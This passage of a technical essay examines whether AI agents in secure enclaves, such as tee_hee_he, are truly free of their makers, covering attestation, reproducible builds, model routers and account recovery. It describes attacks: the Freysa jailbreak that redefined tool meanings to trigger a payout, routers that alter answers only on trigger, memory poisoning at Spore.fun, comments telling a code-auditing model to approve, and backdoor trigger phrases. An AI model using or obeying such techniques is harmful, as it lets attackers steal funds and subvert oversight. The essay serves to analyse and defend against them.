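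These experiments concern SGX and don't show that tee_hee_he's timer was vulnerable. Nous Research does not say which clock the program used, and there is no sign that anyone interfered with it. But the makers controlled the machine and would have benefited from an early release. An observer on day 3 therefore had to check the timer in the source code as well as the lock-out.

A blockchain can enforce a time delay on a wallet. *tee hardened autonomous agent wallet with simplicity pre execution* (2026), a proposal for an agent that holds bitcoin, includes a fallback in case the enclave fails. After 144 blocks, or about 24 hours, a group of human administrators can take control of the money if enough of them sign. Because the Bitcoin network measures the wait in blocks, changing the clock on the agent's machine would not get the administrators the money sooner. X does not wait for blocks before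 accepting a login, so protecting an X password with a delay still requires an enclave.

### What happened after the seventh day

The release was due on the afternoon of 5 November 2024. Nobody appears to have published whether the program printed the passwords, whether the makers logged in, or whether they handed the account to another program. The code repository's listing shows a change on 7 November, two days later, but not what changed. A later copy of Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* still mentions the seven-day recovery period but gives no outcome.

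The agent seems to have kept running after its first week. *TEE.CEO*, a description of an entry in the ETHGlobal hackathon held in Bangkok that November, introduces another agent that "runs in Intel TDX alongside tee_hee_he". One of tee_hee_he's creators contributed to the entry and another gave guidance, so they were in a position to know. The description does not show who had the password.

The makers could have given the agent exclusive control again by repeating the lock-out with new passwords and a new quote. The README links to only one quote, so unless a later one turns up, it is sensible to assume that a human could have written any post on the account from 5 November onward.

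### Permission for a single post

Teleport had already worked on a smaller version of the same problem. When an X user authorizes an app, the permission is usually much broader than the task requires. For example, an app that needs to post once can post anything until the user revokes its access. Teleport's "post once" links keep the access token in an enclave and let a friend publish one post from the user's account, after which the link stops working. The user can also set a rule, such as allowing only friendly posts about cute cats, and the enclave uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether the proposed post complies.

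The project with the sealed key, a livestreamed magic show for the Azuki collection of digital characters, applied this to a single event. Volunteers from the audience authorized an app, and the enclave could use each volunteer's token for only one post. A smart contract on the Arbitrum blockchain recorded which tokens the enclave had used, to guard against the server's operator restoring an old copy of the enclave's files in which a used token still looked unused. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the program got its blockchain data from an outside company, and that false data from that company could disrupt the safeguard.

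The volunteers kept their passwords. They could post normally, delete the show's post or withdraw their permission in X's settings, so they didn't need a timed release to regain control. Sun and colleagues call this partial encumbrance because the enclave has exclusive control of only the token, and they consider it sufficient for a magic show. *TEEvil* (2019) had described an enclave that takes owners' existing passwords and rents out their web accounts under rules they choose.

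Full encumbrance is necessary when someone relies on the owner being unable to act. *Liquefaction* (2024) gives the example of a briber who rents a private key to cast its owner's vote. The briber must be sure that the owner cannot also use the key and override that vote. tee_hee_he's followers needed the same assurance about its makers, so keeping the access token in the enclave was not enough, and the makers had to give up the passwords too.

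## Checking that the published code is the code that runs

The lock-out kept tee_hee_he's makers away from its X account only if the enclave ran the program they had published (condition 2). A valid quote alone does not establish this, because nobody can tell from a hash whether the program is honest. Someone has to build the program from readable source code and get the same hash.

### The verification procedure

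A full check goes as follows:

1. Obtain the source code, in the exact version that the deployer claims to run.

2. Build it, which means turning it into the files that the machine executes, with the same compiler, libraries and settings that the deployer used.

3. Compute the expected measurement. A software tool repeats the hashing that takes place at launch. The tool for dstack also works on a computer without Intel's TDX, according to an audit of dstack by the security firm zkSecurity.

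4. Fetch a fresh quote, with a random number from the verifier in its report data.

5. Verify the signature chain up to the chip maker's key, and check that the firmware is up to date.

6. Compare the measurement in the quote with the expected one.

7. Read the code for back doors, such as a function that sends the password to the deployer or a hidden command that adds text to the prompt.

Most followers of an agent could not do this check themselves. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few skilled people can do it and publish the measurement they obtain. Everyone else then relies on those people instead of on the deployer.

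The comparison takes more work on TDX, because a TDX quote contains five measurements. The processor fixes one of them at launch, and software can extend the other four while the machine starts and runs. In dstack, zkSecurity explains, the registers RTMR0 to RTMR2 identify the operating system and RTMR3 identifies the application. Among other things, RTMR3 covers the compose hash, which is the hash of a configuration file that lists the agent's containers. (A container image packages a program together with the libraries it needs.)

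RTMR3 combines the compose hash with other startup events in a single value. The register starts at zero, and at each startup event the machine replaces its value with SHA384(old value followed by the hash of the event). The machine also provides a log of the events. In a tutorial by Phala, the verifier replays ten events from the log and checks that the result equals RTMR3 in the quote. If anyone has altered the compose hash in the log, the two values differ.

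### A build that fails because of a timestamp

Suppose a deployer publishes an agent's source code and a container image whose digest, or hash, is a31f. (The hashes here are invented and shortened; a real SHA-384 hash has 96 characters.) The configuration file refers to the image by that digest. A verifier fetches a fresh quote, confirms that its signature chain is valid and replays the log, which gives e97b. This matches RTMR3 in the quote, so the enclave started image a31f. She still doesn't know whether a31f came from the published source, so she builds the source herself. All other startup events stay the same.

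| Build | Date stored in the image | Image digest | RTMR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's release | 3 March, 09:14 | a31f | e97b |
| Verifier's first build | 5 March, 16:40 | c806 | 42d9 |
| Verifier's second build, with the date set by hand | 3 March, 09:14 | a31f | e97b |
| Source with a back door added | 3 March, 09:14 | 77b2 | 0c3a |

Her first build doesn't match the deployer's, although the source is identical, because the build tool wrote the current time into the image. The hash c806 doesn't show whether the difference is harmless, since a back door would also have caused a mismatch. She can unpack the deployer's image, find the timestamp and build again with it. If the deployer had published only the digest, she could only have guessed at the cause.

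### Why images are hard to reproduce

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 deployments of enclave software and found that 91 per cent failed this test. In 88 cases the developers had left unpublished the source code, something to compare a build with, or both. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27. Seven gave the right measurement from public instructions alone, and three more did after the developers supplied missing details.

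Some of those details were trivial. CCF, a Microsoft framework, matched only when the researchers built it at the same folder path as Microsoft's build system did. The documentation for Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs in SGX, listed Ubuntu 22.04, but the official release was built on Debian 11. Enclave versions of the web server Nginx and the database MongoDB could never match, because every build generates a new certificate that is included in the measurement.

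Two builds of an image can differ in more ways than two builds of a single program. A container image is a set of archives, which record when each file changed and who owns it. The build may also process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Build scripts typically install libraries from the internet, so a build in May can pick up newer versions than one in March. A virtual machine image has all these problems on a larger scale because it contains a whole operating system.

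Developers can stop libraries from changing by pinning them, which means naming each one by its hash. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) combines pinning with reproducible build tools, and notes that the standard build process for Amazon's Nitro enclaves is generally not reproducible. Tools such as Nix, Bazel and Yocto make pinning easier. Among the non-academic projects that Wilde and colleagues examined, three of the seven that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that specified no build system. Seven projects is a small sample, and developers who choose these tools may care more about reproducibility to begin with. Ten of the twelve SGX developers the researchers interviewed neither prioritized nor considered reproducibility.

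None of the three TDX deployments in the sample was reproducible. A virtual machine from Secret Network, a blockchain platform, came closest, with a matching launch measurement and one matching register out of four. The sample also includes an SGX program from Phala, but not dstack.

Dstack makes the task smaller by separating the operating system from the application. Agents on the same version of dstack can share one operating system image. Dstack's developers build this image reproducibly, so one careful person can check it for everybody. According to the dstack guide *Computing Measurements*, the measurements also depend on how many processors and how much memory the virtual machine has, so a mismatch is not always a sign of tampering.

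The deployer remains responsible for the agent's own containers. The configuration file can refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", but according to Phala's *Chain of Trust*, this makes verification impossible because a tag may point to different images over time. Phala's *Verify Your Application* explains that if the file gives a digest instead, the enclave rejects any image that doesn't match it, even one from a compromised image store.

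Someone still has to connect the image to its source. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough of dstack on the Flashbots forum, calls reproducible builds "often impractical for complex applications" and suggests building the image inside an enclave instead. The enclave fetches one exact version of the source, builds the image and produces an attestation quote that covers the result. The verifier checks this quote instead of repeating the build, so timestamps no longer matter.

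In return, the verifier has to trust the build program and its compiler. Imamura (2026) warns in *Attestable Audit* that a malicious compiler would defeat the check even if its measurement was correct. *Kettle* (2026) describes a similar build system that reduces this risk by making the builder's own image reproducible. Outsiders can then inspect one builder and use it for many programs.

### Settings outside the measurement

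A matching measurement is informative only about what went into the hash. *Kettle* gives the example of the kernel command line, a list of options that the operating system reads as it starts. If the measurement left it out, the host could change those options unnoticed. On dstack, the command line contains the hash of the disk image that holds the operating system's programs, so a host that could edit the command line might start different programs. Dstack does measure the command line, according to Lit Protocol's *Chain of Trust*, a checklist for a service that runs on dstack.

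Environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts, are harder to cover. Developers commonly use them for API keys. If a configuration file contains only a placeholder for such a value, the file's hash covers the variable's name but not its value. The deployer can't write an API key into the file, because verifiers need to read the file and would learn the key. Putting a secret inside the measured program prevents verifiers who don't have the secret from reproducing the measurement. Wilde and colleagues, for example, could not reproduce the measurement of Secret Network's SGX program because Secret Network signs it with an undisclosed key.

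A deployer could steer an agent through an unmeasured variable even if the agent's code looks flawless. One variable might add a sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to praise a certain coin. Another might set the address of the language model, so that the agent sends its questions to a server the deployer runs. If a variable set the length of a timed release, the deployer could choose seven minutes and publish code that appears to wait seven days. A variable might also turn on a debugging mode that writes every password to the log.

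Anyone who reads the source can see which variables the program accepts, but not which values it received. The simplest remedy is to put every setting that isn't secret into the measured file. If the deployer has to supply a value at launch, the program can add the value's hash to RTMR3, which zkSecurity notes applications can use to record data and events. The deployer then publishes the value, and verifiers check it against the log.

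The same precaution applies to whatever the program loads after it starts, including prompt files, plug-ins and the first contents of the agent's memory. A program that downloads its prompt from a web address without checking a hash lets the owner of that address rewrite the prompt at any time.

### Could outsiders verify tee_hee_he?

Nous Research based its case on this procedure, writing that anyone could download the code, reproduce the measurement and compare it with the attestation. But the launch post had "TODO" placeholders instead of links to the quote, the container image and the virtual machine image, and all three placeholders were still there in June 2026. A link near the end of the post is supposed to lead to the measurement.

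The README by Nous Research and Teleport fills two of the gaps by linking to a file containing the quote and to the container image's page on Docker Hub. It has no link to the virtual machine image, no expected measurement and no instructions for an exact rebuild. Its four-line "Quick Start" is about deploying an agent. A verifier would have had to work out which version of dstack, which compiler and which libraries the makers used, and how large the virtual machine was. It is also unclear whether the measurements covered the API keys and other secrets the makers passed in.

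The post's explanation of the quote may also have misled people. Nous Research mentions only one of the five measurements, MRTD, which the processor fixes at launch. In the version of dstack that zkSecurity audited, the application's hash is in RTMR3, so an honest agent and a puppet on the same operating system image could have identical MRTD values. If the 2024 version worked this way too, someone who compared only MRTD would have learned nothing about the agent.

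No one outside the team appears to have published a reproduction of tee_hee_he's measurement, though someone may have reproduced it privately. The makers published both code and a quote, which would have been risky if the two didn't match, so their claim is plausible. But condition 2 remains unconfirmed for tee_hee_he, even though it did more than the other agents to make the condition checkable.

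Even after a successful rebuild, someone would still have had to read the code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes an enclave program that only passes queries to language models and is small enough for one user, or the user's coding agent, to review. The design also records each approved measurement in a public log, so that an operator cannot show different users different versions. The paper acknowledges that, even for this small program, a review makes things harder for a malicious author but does not rule out a back door. tee_hee_he operated a web browser, kept a memory database and ran an agent loop, so a reviewer had much more to read.

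### Agents with private code

Some deployers have good reasons to keep their code secret. Traders could exploit a trading agent if they knew its rules, and users can manipulate a chatbot more easily once they have its prompt. Without the source, a verifier can still check the quote, but she learns only that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura puts it. She would notice if the deployer replaced the program, because the measurement would change, but she would not know what either program does.

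Allen and colleagues propose that a language model in an enclave audit the private code and bind its verdict to the code's hash. People could then learn the verdict without seeing the code. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) had similarly suggested that a public model check the private code against concerns the user specifies. The paper claims only a "soft guarantee" for the result.

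Imamura works out how to connect a verdict to a running program. Suppose the private source code has the hash 4e9a:

1. A builder in an enclave compiles the source and issues a signed report that source 4e9a produces a program with measurement 71bc.

2. An auditor in an enclave examines the source and issues a signed report that 4e9a, under a stated set of audit instructions, received the verdict "no function outputs the wallet key".

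3. The running agent supplies a fresh quote with the measurement 71bc.

The verifier sees the hashes, the audit instructions and the verdict. The builder's and auditor's reports both contain the source hash 4e9a, and the builder's report and the quote both contain 71bc, so the verdict applies to the running agent. If the deployer had given the auditor a different, harmless program, the auditor's report would contain a different source hash. The builder and the auditor must also be open to inspection, or the deployer could supply an auditor that approves everything.

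Imamura's prototype implements only the auditor, which runs Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems, inside an SGX enclave. It uses no language model. The auditor in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) did use language models, and it caught some false claims. In one case, a project's source files that were supposed to contain cryptographic code were empty. However, the models ran on outside services, which presumably saw parts of the code under audit.

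A back door designed to escape notice is harder to spot than empty files. Allen and colleagues describe adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model err, as "a largely unsolved problem", and researchers have repeatedly broken the proposed defenses. The crudest attack is a comment in the code that tells the auditor to ignore its instructions and approve. *Agentic Witnessing* responds that the comment would appear in the signed transcript of the audit. This helps only if someone reads the transcript, and it doesn't help against a back door disguised as an ordinary programming mistake, which contains no such comment.

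Because the auditor has to be public, the developer can also run a private copy and rewrite the back door until the copy misses it. Even without rewriting anything, as Imamura notes, a developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones. Language models make this easier because their answers vary. If an auditor catches a certain back door 95 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, 50 attempts have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one clean verdict (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Imamura advises users to prescribe the audit instructions instead of accepting whatever verdict the developer presents. This prevents the developer from choosing an easy audit, but the developer can still repeat the prescribed audit until it gives a clean verdict.

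A deployer can also reduce what the auditor has to judge by keeping less code private. The code that generates keys, changes passwords and sends data out of the enclave could be public, while the secret trading rules sit in a separate part that can only propose trades. Imamura describes a comparable arrangement, an open-source server running a proprietary model. With this split, outsiders could confirm that nobody else holds the wallet's key. They still could not tell whether the secret rules favor the deployer, so the public part would also have to limit where the money can go.

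## Language models and inputs from outside the enclave

For each post, tee_hee_he's program sent a prompt out of the enclave to OpenRouter and acted on the text that came back. Rebuilding the program and finding no back door in it would therefore not have shown who chose tee_hee_he's words. Nous Research kept the accounts, the memory database and the agent loop inside the enclave but trusted OpenRouter with the model. A copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms lists this reliance among the current limitations. According to the launch post, an agent's memory, loop and model must all be tamper-proof, but outsiders could not check that the model was.

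### The path of one request

Several parties handle a single request:

1. The program assembles its prompt. Whoever can edit the character description or the memory influences the answer here.

2. The program sends the prompt to a web address, along with an API key that identifies the paying account. Whoever chose the address also chose who answers.

3. The routing service decrypts the prompt, picks a company that runs the requested model and forwards the prompt over a second encrypted connection.

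4. That company, the model provider, runs the model. It could also add instructions to the prompt or run a cheaper model under the same name.

5. The answer returns through the routing service, and the program carries it out.

A router has to hold the traffic in readable form in both directions, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains, and the agent cannot tell whether the answer it receives is exactly what the provider sent. The encrypted connection proves only that the answer came from the router's address. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for oracles, which fetch outside data for blockchain programs. An oracle can show that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is correct.

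Sometimes the deployer chooses the address of the model service. In *Secure AI Agent*, an example program from the dstack project, the deployer supplies the API key at launch and can also replace the default service. The README warns that prompts then leave the encrypted environment if the new service isn't confidential. The deployer could also enter the address of his own server and answer the agent himself.

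Hosting services differ on whether the measurement covers such settings. According to EigenCloud's *configure environment variables*, variables in the container's launch settings are part of the measurement and visible to outsiders, while secrets belong in a separate encrypted file. Phala's *set secure environment variables* says a deployer can send a new set of encrypted secrets when rolling an app back. If the model's address is among those secrets, the deployer could change it after a verifier has checked the agent.

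### A forged answer and a valid quote

Suppose an agent has 10 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and gives small grants to artists. Each day it sends the model three applications and asks for a recipient's address and an amount. The agent's published code signs whatever payment the model specifies. One day the model answers "0.1 ETH to applicant B". The routing service changes the amount to 9.5 ETH and replaces the applicant's address with its own. The altered answer has the right format, so the program signs the payment with a key that no human has ever seen, and the Ethereum network accepts it.

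A verifier who requests a fresh quote that evening will find nothing wrong, because the enclave ran the published code without interference and the measurement matches. The forgery doesn't show in the agent's log either, since the log records the forged answer as the model's. Someone could send the same prompt to the same model again, but a different answer would prove little, because models answer partly at random.

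In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid language-model routers, bought on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted stores, and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine routers injected malicious code into answers. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one drained ETH from an account whose private key the researchers had exposed.

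Two of the routers used triggers to avoid detection. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains, a router can wait for a certain keyword, tool or number of requests before it changes anything, so an auditor who sends a limited set of test queries sees only unaltered answers. In the grants example, the trigger could be a wallet balance above 5 ETH.

These were mostly free services of unknown origin, and the results are not evidence against OpenRouter, which has an established business to lose. But Liu and colleagues found that no model provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. An agent that uses a reputable router therefore relies on the router's reputation, much as Truth Terminal's followers relied on Ayrey's.

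### Dictating, biasing and refusing

The parties along the path differ in what they can do to an agent.

| Party | Dictate an answer | Bias the answers | Refuse to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the API account | Not with the key alone | Only if account settings can change the model or the prompt | Yes, by deleting the key or not paying |
| Whoever sets the model's address | Yes, by entering the address of his own server | Yes | Yes |
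| Routing service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People who write to the agent | Only if they find a message that works | Yes | No |

An agent fails condition 3 if someone outside the enclave can dictate its model's answers. tee_hee_he failed it because OpenRouter and the provider behind it could have written any of the agent's posts. There is no sign that either did.

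Bias is harder to detect. Someone running a router could request ten drafts from the model and forward only the one they prefer, just as an operator can. A provider could add a sentence to the prompt that recommends a certain coin, or switch to a model with different tendencies. These changes would not determine what a particular post says, but over hundreds of posts they would change what the agent promotes.

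A router that refuses to answer usually stops an agent without steering it. But if the program tries again after every failed request, a router that reads the answers can steer the agent by discarding unwanted ones. Suppose one answer in ten would approve a certain payment. A router that lets the program try 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9²⁰), without altering any of the answers. An agent can prevent this by treating a failed request as a "no" or by limiting the number of attempts.

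Whoever pays for the model also has some control over the agent. Hu and colleagues point out that the owners of ordinary agents pay for every model call and can end the agent at any time, and that a provider can also end it by banning the account or retiring the API. An enclave can hide the API key from the host operator, but a deployer who opened the account can still cancel the key from outside, as tee_hee_he's makers probably could. An agent could instead pay from its own wallet, which Phala's *Agents IA privés* illustrates with a $24 payment request to a model service. The agent would then not need a sponsor, but the service could still refuse to serve it.

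### Running the model in an enclave

The most direct remedy is to put the model in an enclave as well. This requires a model with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it, and a graphics processor (GPU) that supports enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100. The agent's program checks the GPU machine's quote before sending a prompt. If the quote covers the weights, it identifies the model that will answer.

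Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* describes its own service for running models in GPU enclaves, which runs DeepSeek R1, and similar projects by NEAR AI and RedPill. It calls the loss of performance "minimal", though Phala sells the service. Another Phala page, *ai agents*, lists eight GPU enclave machines with 64 GPUs in total. Chutes' *Agent Hub* listed 19 open-source models in November 2026 and showed whether each runs with confidential computing. An agent that doesn't check this may get a model on an ordinary server. An agent that only uses models in enclaves also can't use closed models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because it can't download their weights.

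The agent's measured code has to perform the check. With Phala's *Private Inference*, the client fetches the quote of the gateway (the server that receives the prompts), checks it locally against a list of accepted versions and gets a receipt with each answer. RedPill offers tools that verify the GPU's attestation and the signatures on answers. A receipt makes the agent safer only if the agent checks it, so a verifier who reads the agent's source should look for the line that stops the program when the check fails.

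*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a small program that moves only the router's traffic handling into an enclave and leaves the model where it is. The program sends prompts only to destinations fixed in its measured code. In the paper's tests, it blocked attempts to rewrite answers, including rewrites set off by a trigger, and added about six milliseconds per request. The router's operator can still make requests fail. The operator can't read the answers but can see how long they are, which may be enough to tell a one-word refusal from a detailed approval.

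The design assumes an honest provider. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites a proposal with the same assumption, under which providers would sign their answers so that nobody in between could change them unnoticed. Both approaches work with closed models and reduce the number of parties that can dictate answers, but the provider can still do so.

Enclaves for models have the same weaknesses as enclaves for agents. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, produced a forged TDX quote that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Software inside an enclave can also have security flaws. zkSecurity's news digest relays NEAR AI's report that attackers got in through a flaw in SGLang, a program that runs language models. The breach exposed user data, 18 older agents and possibly live requests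 to NEAR AI's confidential model service.

A matching hash of the weights also doesn't show that the model has no hidden behavior. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that models on public download sites can contain hidden behavior that a certain phrase triggers. A deployer who fine-tuned the model could have trained in such a phrase before launch and later sent it to the agent from an anonymous account. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights for back doors the way they can read source code.

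### Votes and spending limits

An agent could also ask three providers the same question and go with the majority answer. For an agent that acts every 30 minutes, this means 144 calls a day instead of 48, which it can probably afford. Voting works for choices from a short list, such as which of three artists gets a grant, but not for writing posts, since no two models will write the same one.

If an agent puts a yes-or-no question to three model providers and takes the majority answer, one dishonest provider decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. If those two disagree on a fifth of the questions, the dishonest provider decides that fifth. The providers must also be independent of one another. If the agent reaches all three through one router, whoever runs the router can control all three answers.

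Models can agree on the same mistake even when every intermediary is honest. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports an experiment in which two Claude models, Opus and the smaller Haiku, each operated a crypto wallet in ten tasks. Six tasks contained a planted instruction or a false address. Both models ignored a fake invoice, but both proposed a deposit to a fraudulent bridge (a service for moving money between blockchains) that the documentation recommended. A vote between them would have approved the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, language models acting as judges also let it through.

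Fixed rules stopped the deposit. The wallet's allowlist of recipients did not include the bridge, and a separate guard that checks each transaction against formal conditions also refused to sign. The models had information that they were working on a test network, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money.

*APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest in which people tried to talk a payment agent at an experimental bank into sending money to forbidden recipients. The bank had five levels, with an authorization check outside the model and a $5,000 prize for beating the last level. The cleaned data contain 853 attempts at that level, and nobody won the prize. The result doesn't show how much of the protection came from the check and how much from the model's own refusals.

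These limits protect against a hostile router as well as a deceived model, because the program applies them after the model's answer arrives. They needn't reduce the agent's independence from its operator if the author fixes them before launch and nobody can change them later. But they only cap the loss, so a router that controls an agent with a limit of $50 a day can still take $1,500 in thirty days. A tight allowlist would prevent even that, but it would leave the agent few decisions to make. Spending limits also don't protect against harmful posts on X, where a single sentence may do the damage.

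### Memory poisoning at Spore.fun

Agents on social media read what strangers write to them, even if their model runs in an attested enclave. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a study of Spore.fun, an experiment in which enclave agents finance themselves with memecoins and create new agents. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent from January to April 2025, and 16,268 of them, about 94 per cent, were replies.

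According to the developers, the agents store every mention, reply and quotation of their posts in the enclave, and this memory influences what they write later. Trolls discovered that they could get an agent to echo an insulting phrase by repeating it many times. Hu and Rong compare this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into writing offensive posts within hours of its release in 2016.

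Repetition probably works because such an agent can't fit every stored message into a prompt, so it retrieves a few that resemble the current topic. If it retrieves ten and the trolls have posted 300 near-copies of one phrase, the copies can fill all ten places. The agent's code and model still match the quote. The enclave also protects the false entries, since nobody outside can delete them unless the code provides a way.

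Two other Spore.fun agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code. They had been holding separate conversations for about two weeks when a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring. Adam posted that he wanted no human-interaction features in his line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and deny that it reflects any real intent. They acknowledge that chance played a part and that nobody could reproduce the split. With only two agents, chance alone might explain the difference.

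An agent's memory can affect its payments as well as its posts. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* records a transaction on a test network after a false memory was planted, and one on a live blockchain after a prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for an instruction. Agents can also persuade one another. SecurityWeek reports that a campaign called Bob P2P exploited the trust between cooperating agents to redirect payments from their owners' wallets.

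### Talking Freysa into paying

In Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, an agent guarded a pool of cryptocurrency under instructions never to pay it out. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message, and whoever convinced it to transfer the pool would win. The organizers published the prompt and the source code (Willison, 2024). The price of a message rose to nearly $450 during the game. In total, 195 people sent 482 messages.

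The agent had two tools, `approveTransfer` and `rejectTransfer`. The winner wrote that the session had ended and a new one was starting in an administrator's terminal, then told the model to output only a tool call, with no refusal or explanation. The winner also redefined the tools, claiming that `approveTransfer` was for incoming money and that accepting contributions did not violate the order to protect the treasury, and then offered to contribute $100. The model called `approveTransfer`, and the program paid the winner $47,316.05, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*.

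An enclave would have made no difference, because the program ran as written. The code could have checked whether $100 had arrived, but a rule that blocked every payout would have ended the game.

### Is a persuadable agent under someone's control?

On one view, the winner who got Freysa to pay influenced a single decision but did not control the agent, just as a swindler who deceives a bank clerk once does not run the bank. The 481 messages before the payment had failed, and no sender could count on success. Condition 3 would then still hold, because it allows for an agent that reads and responds to strangers.

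The comparison fails if the trick can be repeated. A clerk who learns of the fraud will be more careful next time, but an enclave agent with a fixed model and no way to update its code may fall for the same message again. Someone who alone knows a message that reliably makes the agent pay can direct it as effectively as someone with the password, and at roughly that point persuasion becomes control. The trolls at Spore.fun had part of this power, because they could make an agent repeat an insult but apparently could not choose its other posts.

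The odds of finding such a message depend on how many attempts a person can make. Freysa's players paid for each attempt, but replies on X cost almost nothing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyzes a large public contest in which people hid instructions in material that agents read. About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, both among some 50,000 that openly ordered the agent to break its rules and among some 103,000 that disguised the instruction as part of an ordinary document.

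A deployer can test thousands of messages on a private copy of the agent, find one that steers it, and send that message from an anonymous account, where it would look like an ordinary reply. Only the deployer can do this if the code is secret. Publishing the code and the prompt lets outsiders run the same tests, and they can then warn people about a weakness or exploit it first. A deployer who has given up every password may therefore still be able to direct the agent, so a spending limit in the published code protects holders of the agent's crypto token better than his loss of access does.

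## Platforms that can suspend or recover an agent's accounts

X can close an agent's account or give it to someone else. Condition 4 requires that no platform can do this. Nous Research writes that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend", and counts tee_hee_he's X account, mailbox and wallet as its property. By that standard only the wallet qualifies, because X and Cock.li, the agent's email provider, could take away the accounts they run without needing the passwords.

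### A private key and a database entry

Nobody can reset the private key to an Ethereum address, even for an owner who has lost it, because no company keeps a registry where it could assign the address a new key.

An X account is an entry in X's database that records a username, an email address, some stored form of the password, and whether the account is active. The password lets a visitor log in, but X's staff can edit the entry without it. They could set a new password, restore an old email address, or suspend the account. An enclave keeps the agent's copy of the password secret, but it can't prevent these changes because the database is on X's computers.

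A platform can also cut off a user's access to money kept with it. *X Money can cut off your account over what you post* (Dina, 2026) reports that a user suspended under X's rules on child safety or on violent and hateful entities also loses access to X Money, X's payment service, and X mails out the balance. If X suspended an agent that kept its money in an Ethereum wallet, the agent would lose its audience on X but keep the money.

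### Ways around a changed password

tee_hee_he's lock-out replaced every credential that its makers had seen. At least five routes to the X account remained.

| Route | Who could use it | Post as the agent? | Silence the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account recovery | X's support staff, or someone who persuades them | Yes | Yes |
| Reset link sent by email | Cock.li, or someone who breaks into its servers | Yes | Yes |
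| Legal order | A court or the police, through X or Cock.li | Possibly | Yes |
| Suspension | X | No | Yes |
| Loss of API access | X, or the owner of the developer app | No | Yes, unless the agent finds another way to post |

Platforms use account recovery to return stolen accounts to their owners. The lock-out may have looked much like a theft to X, since an automated browser changed the password, replaced the email address and deleted the phone number in quick succession. One of the makers could have reported the account as hacked and offered the original email address and phone number as evidence of ownership. If X's staff had believed him, they could have given him the account, and the agent's attestation quote would still have passed verification. There is no sign that any of the makers tried this.

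Outsiders can also take over an account through the platform's internal tools. In July 2020, attackers tricked Twitter employees, got into the company's support tools, and took over accounts including Barack Obama's and Elon Musk's.

The administrator of Cock.li, which hosted the agent's mailbox, could have changed the agent's X password by requesting a reset link and opening it when it arrived. The mailbox had no recovery option, so the person who had registered it could not get back in, but this did not restrict whoever ran the mail server.

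Nous Research also considered running an email server inside the enclave. The agent would then no longer have depended on Cock.li, but it would still have depended on an outsider. Mail systems use the domain name to find the server, so whoever controls the domain can redirect the agent's mail to a different machine.

### The breach at Cock.li

On 16 June 2025 Cock.li confirmed that attackers had exploited a flaw in its webmail software, Roundcube, and stolen more than a million records, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. TechRadar's *Top email hosting provider Cock.li hacked* reported that everyone who had logged in since 2016 was at risk, which probably includes tee_hee_he. Cock.li said that, to the best of its knowledge, the attackers did not obtain passwords or the content of emails. If so, the stolen records would not have been enough to take over the agent's X account.

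The Cock.li breach came more than seven months after the experiment began, so it is weak evidence about the week when the makers claimed to be locked out. But Cock.li's operators blamed a flaw that had been public since 2021, and the service may have been vulnerable to it in October 2024.

After the breach, Cock.li permanently closed its webmail and recommended that users reset their passwords, according to BeyondMachines' *Data Breach at Cock.li email provider exposes over 1 Million user records*. A human customer could quickly install an email program and choose a new password, but an enclave agent with fixed code could do so only if its author had anticipated the need. If the agent read its mail through the webmail site, it would have lost access to its mailbox.

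Authorities can also go to the provider instead of the agent. In December 2015, after someone used a Cock.li address to email the threat that closed Los Angeles's public schools, the service's administrator reported that German authorities had seized one of its hard drives. A disk from a mail server may contain readable mail, including password-reset links that still work. A court could also order X to suspend an account or hand over its private messages, and X could comply without the agent's help. If the makers received the same order, they could truthfully say that they no longer had the password.

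### Who owned the developer app?

tee_hee_he's program obtained its access token inside the enclave, but someone first had to register the app for which X issued the token. A member of the team probably did so, under the Twitter developer account that Nous Research and Teleport list as a requirement, though neither the README nor the launch post names the owner.

The lock-out disconnected the apps that the makers had authorized earlier, but the agent then authorized another app, which belonged to somebody's developer account. The owner of that account could still have silenced the agent by deleting the app or canceling its keys.

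An agent that lost its app would still have its password. It could log in with a scripted browser and post through the website instead of the API, but X forbids this. It could also try to open its own developer account, but it would have to accept the Developer Agreement. X's *Developer Guidelines* describe the agreement as "binding legal terms", and it is unclear whom those terms would bind if a program accepted them. Commercial use also requires a paid tier, so an agent that promotes a coin would presumably need a way to pay X.

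### Rules that an agent may break

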